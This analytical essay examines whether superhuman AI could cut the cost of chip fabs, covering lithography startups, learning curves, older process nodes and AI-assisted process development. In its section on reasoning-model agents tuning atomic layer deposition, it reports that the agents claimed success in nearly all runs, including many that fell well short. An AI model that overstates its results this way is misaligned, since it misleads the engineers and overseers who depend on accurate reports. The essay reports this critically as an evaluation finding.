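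Substrate claims that it could lower the cost of a leading-edge wafer from $100,000 to less than $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises 100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. The $100,000 is a forecast for around 2030, and TSMC reportedly charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer today. At TSMC's average operating margin of 58.7%, that wafer would cost about $12,400 to make, though new processes earn less than the average. A $10,000 wafer would therefore be much cheaper for customers, but most of the price reduction from today's level could come from the manufacturer accepting a smaller profit.

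The most detailed outside analysis is SemiAnalysis's *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025). It modelled a 5 nm-class process and found that Substrate's machine would cut the cost of a wafer by 25% under the most favourable assumptions. It put the machine's price at about $40 million, compared with $400 million for High NA. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but says its analysts had no access to Substrate's confidential information.

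Their assessment of Substrate's results is mixed. Substrate has printed lines 12 nanometres wide with 24-nanometre gaps, so the lines repeat every 36 nanometres. The coming process nodes need them to repeat about every 20 to 22. Substrate's machine aligns layers to within 1.6 nanometres, while ASML's latest standard machines achieve about 0.9, even when different machines print successive layers. Uniformity across the wafer was better than ASML's, if the figures are comparable.

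X-rays also cause problems. Shot noise is worse than with EUV light because each photon carries more energy. Photons that hit the resist release electrons, which travel some distance before they cause a chemical change. This blurs the pattern, and the blur grows with the photon's energy. X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage transistors underneath.

Other observers are more sceptical. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, notes that Substrate had no product for sale when it received its valuation. Fox Chapel Research questioned both the technology and the founders' record, according to Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*. Substrate has exposed wafers with the help of American national laboratories, which is more than many such startups have done, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check its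 speed or cost. 莊, in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, cites experts who expect Substrate to need at least five more years, partly because it must develop new resists, masks and optics.

### When a new printer removes other steps

A machine that prints finer lines can save more than its own price, because chipmakers now use extra steps, called multipatterning, to make finer patterns than their machines can print directly. In the simplest method, the fab prints and etches half of the lines, then does the same for the other half in the gaps. A second method prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for each original line, doubling the number of lines. Both methods need extra deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection.

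Suppose a new lithography machine prints each layer in one exposure and costs a fifth as much as today's machines for the same output. Lithography spending in the $20 billion fab falls from $3.75 billion to $0.75 billion. If the change also removes a fifth of the work for all the other machines, it saves another $2.25 billion, and the fab costs $14.75 billion, or 26% less. The startups are therefore right that their machines could save more than the fab now spends on lithography, but in this example the fab's capital cost is far from collapsing.

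We can also ask how many other steps would have to disappear. If the building shrinks in proportion to the remaining work, the cost in billions of dollars is

C = 0.75 + 16.25 × (1 − x)

where x is the share of non-lithography work that the builder eliminates. Halving the cost of the fab requires x to be 43%. A tenfold fall requires 92%.

Multipatterning must account for far less than 92% of the work, because much of the deposition and etching builds the transistors and fills in the wiring, which would be necessary even with a perfect printer. Patel and colleagues add that chipmakers may prefer to keep some multipatterning, because depositing and etching the thin walls smooths out roughness that the printer leaves behind. Removing most of the steps would require a different kind of transistor or a way to grow structures directly where they belong. Superhuman engineering might find one of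 these, but none of the current startups offers either.

### More output from the same machines

Another approach is to get more chips out of the same process. xLight, a startup whose executive chairman is former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, wants to do this by supplying existing EUV machines with more light. Its free-electron laser accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets, which make them swerve from side to side and emit light. One laser outside the fab could serve up to 20 EUV machines.

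Gelsinger says this would raise wafer output by 30% to 40%, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Finalizes $150M CHIPS Award for xLight to Advance Next-Generation EUV Lithography* (2026). With a 35% increase, a fab would need 26% fewer EUV machines. Even if EUV accounted for the whole lithography budget, that would save about $1 billion, or 5% of the cost of the fab, not counting the cost of the laser. Patel and colleagues expect other factors, such as the speed of the wafer tables and the heating of the mirrors, to limit the gain.

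xLight had not exposed any wafers when they wrote. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has since announced a final award of $150 million for the construction of a prototype in Albany, New York. xLight also has to compete with ASML, which has already demonstrated a 1,000-watt source of its own.

Keeping ordinary machines busier may cut capital costs more than brighter light would. Most contract fabs make many different chips, so their machines spend time waiting for wafers or changing settings. EVWire's *Tesla Terafab is difficult but probably not rocket science says Elon Musk* reports that Musk plans to dedicate each fab to a single design. If this raised the share of time machines spend working from 75% to 90% (both assumed figures), the capital per wafer would fall by 17%. The owner would need steady demand for one design over several years, which an AI system that builds chips for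 its own use might well have.

Yield improvements can be larger still. Samsung's yield on 2 nm chips rose from about 60% to about 80% during 2026, according to CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), which relays figures from the technology press. That cuts the capital cost per working chip by 25% without any new machines. But yields can't exceed 100%, so a fab already at 80% can increase its output of working chips by at most 25%.

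These savings multiply if a builder achieves all of them. The new printer and the dirtier hall would together cut the fab's cost to about $13.1 billion. With Samsung's gain in yield and the gain from a single design also included, capital per working chip would fall 2.4-fold. An established chipmaker with good yields would gain less, because it has already made some of these improvements.

### Settling for an older process node

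A builder could also make less advanced chips. VSMC's fab makes 130 nm to 40 nm chips, which take fewer steps and need no EUV machines. Samsung's new Texas plant will process up to 50,000 wafers a month at 2 nm. A $20 billion fab of that size costs $33,000 for each wafer of yearly capacity, more than twice VSMC's $14,800.

But a wafer from the older fab holds far fewer transistors. Nvidia's 2011 processor for scientific computing, made on a 40 nm process, has 3 billion transistors on 520 square millimetres. Its 2022 H100, made on a 4 nm-class process, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 17 times as many per unit of area. To supply the same number of transistors, the older fab has to process 17 wafers for every leading-edge wafer. That takes $252,000 of capital instead of $33,000, or about 7.5 times as much per transistor.

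Yield slightly favors the older fab. VSMC says its first sample lot yielded more than 99%, compared with Samsung's 80%, and this difference would reduce the ratio to about 6. But older transistors switch more slowly, and a 2 nm process is denser than the one used for the H100.

Old chips also use more electricity. Google engineers estimated in 2021 that a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at 45 nm and 0.34 at 7 nm, a 3.2-fold difference. TSMC advertised that its next node after 7 nm would use 30% less power. A 40 nm chip therefore needs roughly four times as much energy as a 4 nm-class chip for the same operation. This figure excludes improvements in chip design, which a builder could also use on the older node.

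The extra electricity needs power plants, cooling and buildings, and these cost more than the fab. Bernstein's estimate for Musk's terawatt target works out at $5 of fab capital for each watt of chips made per year. If the fab runs for five years, that is $1 per watt of chips. The table uses a round figure of $12 per watt for the data centre and its power supply, based on present construction. It shows the capital needed to do the work of one watt of leading-edge chips.

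| | Leading-edge chips | 40 nm chips | 40 nm chips from a free fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 watt | 4 watts | 4 watts |
| Fab capital | $1 | $7.50 | $0 |
| Data centre and power supply | $12 | $48 | $48 |
| Total | $13 | $55.50 | $48 |

Even if the 40 nm fab were free, the older chips would need 3.7 times as much capital in total. A superhuman engineer would presumably make data centres and power plants cheaper too, which would narrow the gap. But if the leading-edge fab still cost $1 per watt, the older chips with a free fab would need less total capital only after data centres and power supply had fallen below 33 cents per watt, a 36-fold reduction.

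Old nodes still make sense for chips that do little computing. VSMC's customers want these chips for managing power and reading sensors in vehicles, robots and factories. A self-expanding industry would need a great many of them and could probably make them in simple, cheap fabs without losing much.

For computing, a smaller step back, to 7 nm, looks more attractive. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 without EUV machines, which, as LaPedus recounts, it first used the following year in an improved version of that node. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 processor has two-thirds as many transistors per unit of area as the H100. At about 1.4 times the power for the same work, 7 nm processors would add nearly $5 to the cost of the data centre and its power supply for each watt of leading-edge processors they replaced, several times the leading-edge fab's capital cost per watt. A builder who could buy EUV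 machines should therefore do so, but one who faced a queue until 2029 or 2030 might still choose 7 nm to start producing useful processors sooner with the older machines.

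## Whether greater intelligence moves or steepens the learning curve

Most of the startups' machines are still prototypes. Their makers expect costs to fall with practice, as manufacturers' costs usually do. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given plane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. Similar curves fit many other products, and economists call the pattern Wright's law:

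c = c₀ × (x ÷ x₀)⁻ᵇ

Here c is the cost of one unit once makers have produced x units in total, c₀ is the cost when the total was x₀, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the learning rate, the percentage saved per doubling, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. The 200th unit then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much.

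Small differences in the learning rate matter a great deal for large falls in cost:

| Learning rate | Doublings for a tenfold fall in cost | Increase in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million-fold |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,300-fold |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88-fold |
| 40% | 4.5 | 23-fold |

### Learning rates in practice

*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey that found the great majority of published learning rates to be between 5% and 40%. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, lists how many doublings of output it takes to halve costs in several groups of industries. Most of its figures come from a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues. Converted to learning rates, they range from 24% to 50% for hardware, 7% to 50% for chemicals and 7% to 29% for energy. Forethought also gives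 a figure for robots that implies a learning rate of 50%, but the investment firm behind it doesn't publish its data.

The same list includes computer chips under Moore's law, with only 0.2 doublings needed to halve the cost. That figure comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues that measured research effort, not the number of chips produced, so the 97% learning rate it implies doesn't measure how much a chipmaker saves by making more chips.

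Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured that more directly, using quarterly data from individual firms on seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20%. The usual figure had been 28%, which came from comparing average prices with the industry's total output. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller learning effects in memory chips after accounting for firms that make several products at once, and finds that firms learn more early in a chip's life.

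Much of this learning consists of raising the yield. Irwin and Klenow say that up to 90% of a new chip's output may be defective at first, and that the defective share can fall below 10% with experience. If the cost of a processed wafer stays the same, going from a 10% to a 90% yield cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. At a 20% learning rate, a reduction that large takes about ten doublings of cumulative output. The next generation of chips starts with a low yield again.

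### A jump or a steeper slope

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, have debated what would happen to these curves if a superintelligence took over from human engineers. Kokotajlo expects it to need fewer doublings to halve a cost, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice. Davidson expects the slope to stay the same. He supposes that a superintelligence would learn ten times as much from each unit, which would act like a sudden tenfold increase in experience. Costs would then keep falling by the usual percentage per doubling.

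At a 20% learning rate, ten times the experience only halves the cost, and a thousand times cuts it about ninefold. These diminishing returns make mass production a slow way to reduce costs, and they also limit what a builder gains by learning more from each unit.

The jump also takes time unless the AI can learn more from past production, for instance by studying old factory records. The table shows how far total output must grow, under different assumptions, if the AI learns faster only from the units it makes itself. It counts everything made before the AI took over as 1.

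| Builder | For a tenfold fall in cost | For a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Human firms, 20% learning rate | 1,300 | 1.6 million |
| AI that learns 10 times as much per unit, 20% | 130 | 160,000 |
| AI that learns 1,000 times as much per unit, 20% | 2.3 | 1,600 |
| AI with a 40% learning rate | 23 | 520 |

The AI with the steeper curve needs less than a fifth of the output that Davidson's AI needs to cut costs tenfold, and about a three-hundredth of the output to cut them a hundredfold.

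Kokotajlo asked whether Davidson's reasoning would also apply to lower intelligence, as when mediocre ten-year-olds run a robot factory with their rich parents' money. If intelligence only shifts the curve, the children should eventually make robots as good and cheap as Tesla's, after producing perhaps ten times as many. Davidson thought they might never make a working robot, or might get stuck at a very high price.

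Kokotajlo also predicted that data would show somewhat different slopes for different car companies. Davidson agreed that this could happen for a while, but expected the slopes to become equal if output kept growing by large factors. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Many observers in the 1980s believed that Japanese chipmakers learned faster than American ones, but Irwin and Klenow found no difference. In American shipbuilding during the Second World War, however, the rate of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of ship built in the same yard. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer take this 1945 finding as a sign that good management matters (*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, 2020). All these firms employed ordinary people, so we may learn little about a superintelligence from the differences between them.

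Davidson objects to a steeper slope mainly because it makes the AI's advantage per unit grow without limit. Suppose the AI has a learning rate of 40% and humans have 20%. After a tenfold increase in output, the AI reaches a cost that humans would reach only after a 195-fold increase, so it has learned roughly 19 times as much per unit. After a thousandfold increase, it has learned about 7,400 times as much per unit. Davidson saw no reason for this advantage to keep growing.

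Kokotajlo replied that the ratio becomes extreme whenever the weaker learner hits a plateau or good engineers get something right the first time. Modern engineers can calculate loads and measure precisely, so they might build a working rope bridge over a chasm on the first attempt, while an ancient culture might have failed a thousand times first. He also guessed that the price of firewood stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, despite huge growth in output, until people had machines to cut and carry it.

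Davidson accepted that learning curves flatten as a technology approaches its limits, and that researchers then have to find a new technology with its own curve. If we treat these successive technologies as one long curve, it should flatten only near the limits of physics or of its designers' ability to invent. A superintelligence could then continue along the same curve past the point where humans stopped, and its advantage would become enormous even if the slope stayed the same.

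By the end, the two were fairly close. Davidson suggested that a superintelligence might find better ways to organise research, much as the scientific method improved on blind trial and error, and might learn 10,000 times as much as humans do. If that gain arrived gradually, it would look like a steeper curve for a long time. At a 20% learning rate, it would eventually make products about 19 times cheaper. Their disagreement about the slope therefore matters little for a tenfold fall in cost, but it matters more for a hundredfold fall, or if the AI's advantage per unit is only tenfold.

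### Searching by trial and error

Davidson also said the slope could change if the curves exist because people become less productive as a technology grows more complex. He thought it more likely that the work itself becomes harder. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes a simple way this could happen.

In their model, a technology consists of components, which can be parts or process steps, and each has a cost. Changing one component also changes the cost of others. In a fab, for example, hotter processing in one step can damage layers that earlier steps have built. An engineer in the model improves the technology by repeating the same procedure:

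1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
3. Keep the change if the total cost of that group has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose each component affects d components, including itself, and every new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. Once the group's cost has halved, an improvement has to fit into a space half as large in each of d directions, so an attempt is 2ᵈ times less likely to succeed. Each success still removes a similar fraction of the remaining cost. Halving the cost therefore takes about 2ᵈ times as many attempts as before. More generally,

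c ∝ t^(−1 ÷ (γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. (With equally likely costs, γ is 1.) If attempts rise in step with output, γd = 3 gives a learning rate of about 21%, close to the rate for memory chips.

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. The component that is slowest to improve sets the long-run slope, and McNerney and colleagues call the corresponding value of d the design complexity. A technology with one such bottleneck goes through long periods of little progress between large gains.

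The model supports Davidson's view if an AI simply makes more attempts. Making ten times as many attempts per unit shifts the curve without changing its slope. The same is true if the AI simulates ten designs and builds the best one, provided its simulations are accurate.

But an AI could steepen the curve by changing the design so that its components affect each other less. With γ at 1, a tenfold fall in cost takes roughly 1,000 times as many attempts when d is 3, but only 100 times as many when d is 2. McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could speed up a technology's long-run improvement this way. This may be difficult in a fab, because all the steps act on the same wafer, but it could work well for the machines. For example, a pump is easy to replace with a better one if other parts barely depend on it.

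The slope would also change if the AI kept increasing the number of simulated attempts per unit. If that number doubled with each doubling of cumulative output, total attempts would grow with the square of output, and a learning rate of 21% per doubling of output would become 37%. The search would be no more efficient per attempt, but most attempts would no longer require a factory. This seems to me the most plausible way for Kokotajlo to be right, because computing power could grow much faster than the number of machines a factory makes.

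The model's engineer ignores everything learned from earlier attempts. McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and past designs. They also say that γ partly reflects how effective inventors are, so superhuman engineering might lower it and steepen the curve directly. Nobody has a good way to measure γ independently, so we can't use the model to estimate by how much.

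### Does making more of something cause the fall?

The argument assumes that cumulative output brings costs down. But falling costs can also raise output, because cheaper products sell better. Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to output, such as better materials from another industry.

The economist William Nordhaus showed how easily these effects can look like learning. Suppose a product's costs fall by 5% a year whatever its makers do. Demand would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds another 1%. Output then grows by about 10% a year while costs fall by 5%. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives a b of 0.5, or a learning rate of 29%, even though practice did nothing to lower costs.

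More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies. Wright's law did about as well as assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. For most products, cumulative output grows at a fairly steady rate, so the two methods predict nearly the same costs.

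The Second World War offers a better test because the United States ordered weapons based on battlefield needs rather than low prices. Orders rose very fast and later fell, so output did not simply grow with time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and production peaked at 400 a month that September. Output then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer collected three sets of wartime data and separated the effect of experience from a general trend over time. The learning rates below follow from their estimates.

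| Data | Learning rate if experience explains everything | Learning rate after allowing for a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally, and the version published in 2022, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, reaches the same result. The estimate for contract prices is less certain than the others, and the effect of experience varied widely across products.

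The steepest curve in the table measures labour, which can be misleading for a question about capital. A shipyard can build each ship with fewer workers by buying more cranes and welding machines. According to a 2001 study that Lafond and colleagues cite, much of the supposed learning in building Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, came from such extra equipment. The wartime unit costs, which include capital, fell by only 4% per doubling.

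If output explains only part of the fall in costs, expanding production alone should reduce costs less than the usual learning curves imply. At a learning rate of 7%, a tenfold fall would take more than 30 doublings of cumulative output. But some of the remaining fall may come from research and ideas borrowed from other industries, which a superintelligence could pursue without waiting for more units to be built. The wartime data don't show how much came from these sources, because the time trend combines everything unrelated to a product's own output.

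Even the gains that seem to come from experience may depend on deliberate work. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip-making to engineers' efforts to raise yields and cut costs, rather than to volume alone. Some of what they learn applies only where they developed the process, so it is lost when a company moves production elsewhere. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of a chemical company in which costs followed output most closely for products with their own research projects. The company had more reason to improve a process when it expected to make a lot of the product. An AI might do this work before production starts, although it would still have to learn how each new plant differs from the last.

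### Inputs that do not get cheaper

Some inputs barely follow a learning curve. Way and colleagues put b close to zero for most minerals and fossil fuels. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 to see how such inputs affect a finished product.

Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of a kilowatt-hour of coal-fired electricity fell by 90%. Power plants turned more of the coal's energy into electricity, ran for more hours and became 5.4 times cheaper to build per kilowatt. After 1970, average efficiency stayed at around 32% to 34%, and construction costs rose, partly because plants needed pollution controls. The price of coal fluctuated throughout but had no long-term trend. Even if plants became much cheaper to build again, the price of coal would limit how far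 the cost of their electricity could fall.

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik argue that coal prices show no trend because traders would act on one. If everyone knew that coal would soon be much more expensive, people would buy it now and store it, which would raise today's price. This limits predictable price changes but doesn't rule out surprises, such as a much better way to mine.

A floor changes the arithmetic of Wright's law. If m is the part of the cost that doesn't fall, then

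c = m + (c₀ − m) × (x ÷ x₀)⁻ᵇ

Materials came to 3.5% of a fab's cost in the rough estimate. If their cost stays fixed, a tenfold fall in the total requires the other 96.5% to shrink to 6.5%. At a 20% learning rate, this takes a 4,400-fold increase in output, compared with 1,300-fold if no part of the cost is fixed. If raw inputs are a fixed 8% of the cost, as in the invented supply chain, it takes a 146,000-fold increase. A builder with a 40% learning rate would need only 39-fold and 180-fold increases, but could not achieve a hundredfold fall in either case without making the inputs cheaper or using less of them.

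### Few machines and expensive doublings

Makers of fab equipment build their largest machines in small numbers, so even a few hundred more can double the total ever built. ASML has sold fewer than 50 EUV machines a year recently. Suppose it has built 300 so far and each costs $200 million. (Both are round numbers, and I use the price as the cost.) The next doubling takes another 300 machines, or about six years at 50 a year. With a 20% learning rate, buyers spend $53 billion during those years, and the cost of a machine falls to $160 million.

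Later doublings need many more machines. Adding up the cost of every machine built until the cost has fallen tenfold gives very different totals for the three kinds of builder:

| Builder | Additional machines | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Human firms, 20% learning rate | 383,000 | $11 trillion |
| AI that learns 10 times as much per unit, 20% | 38,000 | $1.1 trillion |
| AI with a 40% learning rate | 6,500 | $290 billion |

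Bernstein's programme of up to 358 fabs would need about 10,000 machines if each fab had 28. That count is generous because fabs also use older lithography machines for many layers. By the end of the programme, ordinary learning would cut the cost of a machine about threefold, to $64 million. The AI that learns ten times as much per unit would cut it to $31 million, and the one with the steeper curve to $15 million. So even at that scale, human firms could not cut the cost tenfold through practice alone, but an AI with a much steeper curve could.

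If a part is used only in EUV machines, its cumulative output doubles only when the number of machines built doubles, whether each machine contains one of them or a thousand. The large number of parts in each machine therefore doesn't necessarily speed up learning. Parts that also go into cars or robots can improve much sooner, so a designer who wants cheap fab equipment should use them wherever their precision is good enough.

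Cumulative production of a new kind of machine starts from zero, so its first doublings come quickly. The second machine completes the first doubling, and the 1,024th completes the tenth. But the first machine usually costs far more than a mature competitor. Suppose it costs $1 billion and has to compete with an established machine at $200 million. At a 20% learning rate, its maker has to build 148 machines and spend about $43 billion before the cost per machine falls to that level. At a 40% learning rate, it needs only nine machines and less than $4 billion. A builder that could get the design nearly right before making the first machine might avoid most of even that expense.

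## How many physical experiments AI can save

To get a machine or process nearly right before building it, an engineer has to predict how it will behave. Where prediction fails, the engineer has to run an experiment, and usually needs its result before choosing the next one. So

development time = number of successive rounds × time per round

A round can contain several experiments run side by side. Better judgment reduces the number of rounds more than the time per round, which can be months when a wafer has to pass through the whole fab.

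### What a process engineer searches for

Each machine in a fab follows a recipe, a list of settings such as gas flows, pressure, temperature, electrical power and time. In plasma etching, for example, electrical power turns gas into a mixture of ions and reactive fragments that eats into the exposed parts of the wafer. An engineer etching a narrow hole needs settings that make it deep and straight without wearing away the mask that protects the rest of the wafer. A change that improves one of these often makes another worse.

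An etching recipe can easily have 11 settings. If each has ten possible values, there are 100 billion possible recipes, of which engineers test about a hundred. One test costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). Testing every recipe would therefore cost over $100 trillion, or twenty times Bernstein's estimate for a terawatt of chips a year.

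That search covers only a single step, but steps also affect each other. If one machine deposits a film slightly too thick, the fault may appear only when another machine etches it weeks later. A process with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs that might interact.

### A contest between engineers and algorithms

Kanarik and most of her co-authors worked at the toolmaker Lam Research. They turned recipe development into a game in which engineers and algorithms tried to etch a hole in a film of silicon dioxide. The game used a simulated machine because real wafers would have been expensive and varied too much for a fair comparison.

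A player submitted a batch of one or more recipes and received six measurements of each hole and a picture of its cross-section. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. The player who met all six targets at the lowest total cost won. Random guessing was very unlikely to succeed, since only 0.003% of 35,000 random recipes, or one recipe, met the targets.

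The main human players were six process engineers with PhDs, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually changed only one or two settings at a time and submitted about four recipes per batch. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet all the targets at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. The best engineer won with a total cost of $105,000, which would cover 84 recipes in 21 batches if each batch had four.

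The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks a recipe that is predicted to do well or that would give information about a poorly explored region. The researchers ran three versions 100 times each. Every run began with 32 random recipes and continued with one recipe per batch. The algorithms had no built-in knowledge of chemistry and couldn't use the pictures. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The researchers normally stopped a run when its cost reached $105,000, but they let one continue, and it needed $739,000.

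They then gave the algorithms the expert's results up to a certain point, along with a narrower range of settings to search. Even the smallest amount of expert data helped a great deal:

| Algorithm | Runs that beat the expert, alone | With the smallest amount of expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | less than 1% | 20% |
| Version 2 | 2% | 43% |
| Version 3 | 11% | 42% |

With the best-timed handover, the third version reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, half of what the expert had spent. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little guidance, while a later one meant paying for extra experiments that cost more than they were worth, because the algorithm was better than the expert at fine-tuning.

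The game shows how knowledge can replace experiments. The expert's narrower range raised a random recipe's chance of success from about one in 33,000 to one in 370. If each test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, a player would need 15 tests without the narrower range and eight or nine with it, so the expert's knowledge would save six or seven such tests. Fewer than 15 might be enough even without that knowledge, because each test returned six numbers and a picture rather than a yes or no. The winning engineer used 84 recipes, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

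But the combination may not have saved much time. Suppose the expert spent the first $20,000 on four batches of four recipes, and the algorithm spent the other $32,000 on single recipes at $2,000 each. Together they would need 20 rounds, while the expert alone needed 21. To develop a process faster, an algorithm would also have to choose good batches of experiments to run at the same time.

### Algorithms that start with some knowledge

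Kanarik and colleagues expected human expertise to remain essential for the foreseeable future, but also suggested building knowledge of the field into the algorithms. Researchers have since tried this in several ways.

In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to imitate an etching machine and another to work backward from the desired hole to a recipe. The system found a recipe in five trials on the target machine. A senior engineer had needed 84, and the earlier combination of human and algorithm had needed at least 20. One of the researchers had also worked on the Lam study.

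This comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The target machine was itself a simulation, and the count of five trials excludes the data used to train the imitation. The researchers also took the competing results from the Lam study instead of running a new comparison. In the winning recipe, one gas flow was more than twice the highest value in the senior engineers' search range. The software may have found something the engineers had overlooked, or it may have exploited an error in the simulation, and only a test on a real wafer could show which.

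Language models have general knowledge from their training. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, on atomic layer deposition. In this process, a machine exposes the wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts with the surface until no reactive sites remain, after which a longer dose adds no growth. The agents had to find dose times just long enough to produce nearly the full growth.

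In the simplest version of the simulated machine, the growth per cycle, as a share of its maximum, is

g = (1 − u)(1 − v) ÷ (1 − uv)

u and v are the shares of available sites that each gas leaves unreacted, and both shrink exponentially as the doses get longer. In one process, doses of 0.2 seconds give u = 0.37 and v = 0.45, so the film grows at 42% of the maximum rate. The agents didn't know this formula and could see only the growth from each pair of doses. The table gives GPT-5's averages over ten runs for two of the five processes.

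| Process and first guess | Experiments | Final dose time, both gases | Share of full growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reactions, 0.2 seconds each | 11 | 2.0 seconds | 97% |
| Fast reactions, 2 seconds each | 4.7 | 3.6 seconds | 99% |
| Slow reactions, 0.2 seconds each | 18 | 5.6 seconds | 86% |
| Slow reactions, 2 seconds each | 8 | 10.2 seconds | 99% |

The agents claimed success in all but one of 200 runs, including many that stopped well short of full growth. Their answers also depended heavily on the first guess. When reactions were fast, a longer first guess increased dose time by 80% but growth by only two percentage points. A real fab might need more deposition machines to make up for the longer doses.

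*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes similar tests with noisy measurements. Again the agents almost always reported success, although agents given the same starting point chose very different dose times. A human engineer would have to check such results, or the system would need a stricter test for when to stop.

The most impressive results come from optical proximity correction, in which engineers distort the pattern on a mask so that the blurred image on the wafer has the right shape. A recipe can contain tens of thousands of lines, because engineers keep adding rules for shapes that print badly. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model process manuals, tools for editing recipes and a record of lessons from its trials. They allowed it ten trials on each of 20 small pieces of a chip layout.

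On the layer that forms transistor gates, the average worst error in the position of a printed edge fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres. On the lowest layer of wiring, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7. Bayesian optimisation reduced these errors only to 17.9 and 21.8, because it could tune existing settings but not write new rules. When the researchers stopped the model from revising its lessons, the gate layer's error fell only to 8.1, so learning from its own trials helped.

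These trials also ran in software. The layouts came from an academic design kit for 45 nm chips, and no human engineer took part in the comparison. Still, the model was fairly small, and ten trials is few for such a complicated recipe.

### Automated experiments on real machines

The best test on factory equipment involved laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. An expert usually takes two to four weeks to develop a recipe for a new product. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), Leeftink, Doll and colleagues let an algorithm choose 11 settings for three passes of the laser, while a technician ran the machine. The algorithm first used quick optical measurements to find promising recipes, and only then used the slow test, which bends chips until they break.

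On product wafers, the algorithm's recipe made chips as strong as the expert's recipe did, and the machine ran 34% faster. A fab would need about a quarter fewer dicing machines for the same output. Some of the recipes contradicted what engineers commonly believe, and an expert could improve the results further. Several of the researchers work for ASMPT, which makes the machine, and nobody outside the team has confirmed the result. Dicing also tolerates more error than the steps that form transistors.

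Researchers have also automated whole laboratories. In 2023, the A-Lab team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software analysed the products with X-rays and chose new recipes after failures. The lab tried about 350 recipes, or about six per target and 20 a day.

Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the software had often misinterpreted the X-ray patterns and that many of the products were probably known compounds. The robots ran experiments quickly, but a builder that relied on the software's analysis could have based its next experiments on mistakes.

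### When the experiments run on a computer

AI has improved much faster at tasks where an experiment is only a computation. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, reports that the speed-up its models achieved on a piece of code for training AI rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year. Such rapid progress is possible because a model can change the code, run it, measure the exact time and try again without using up a wafer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

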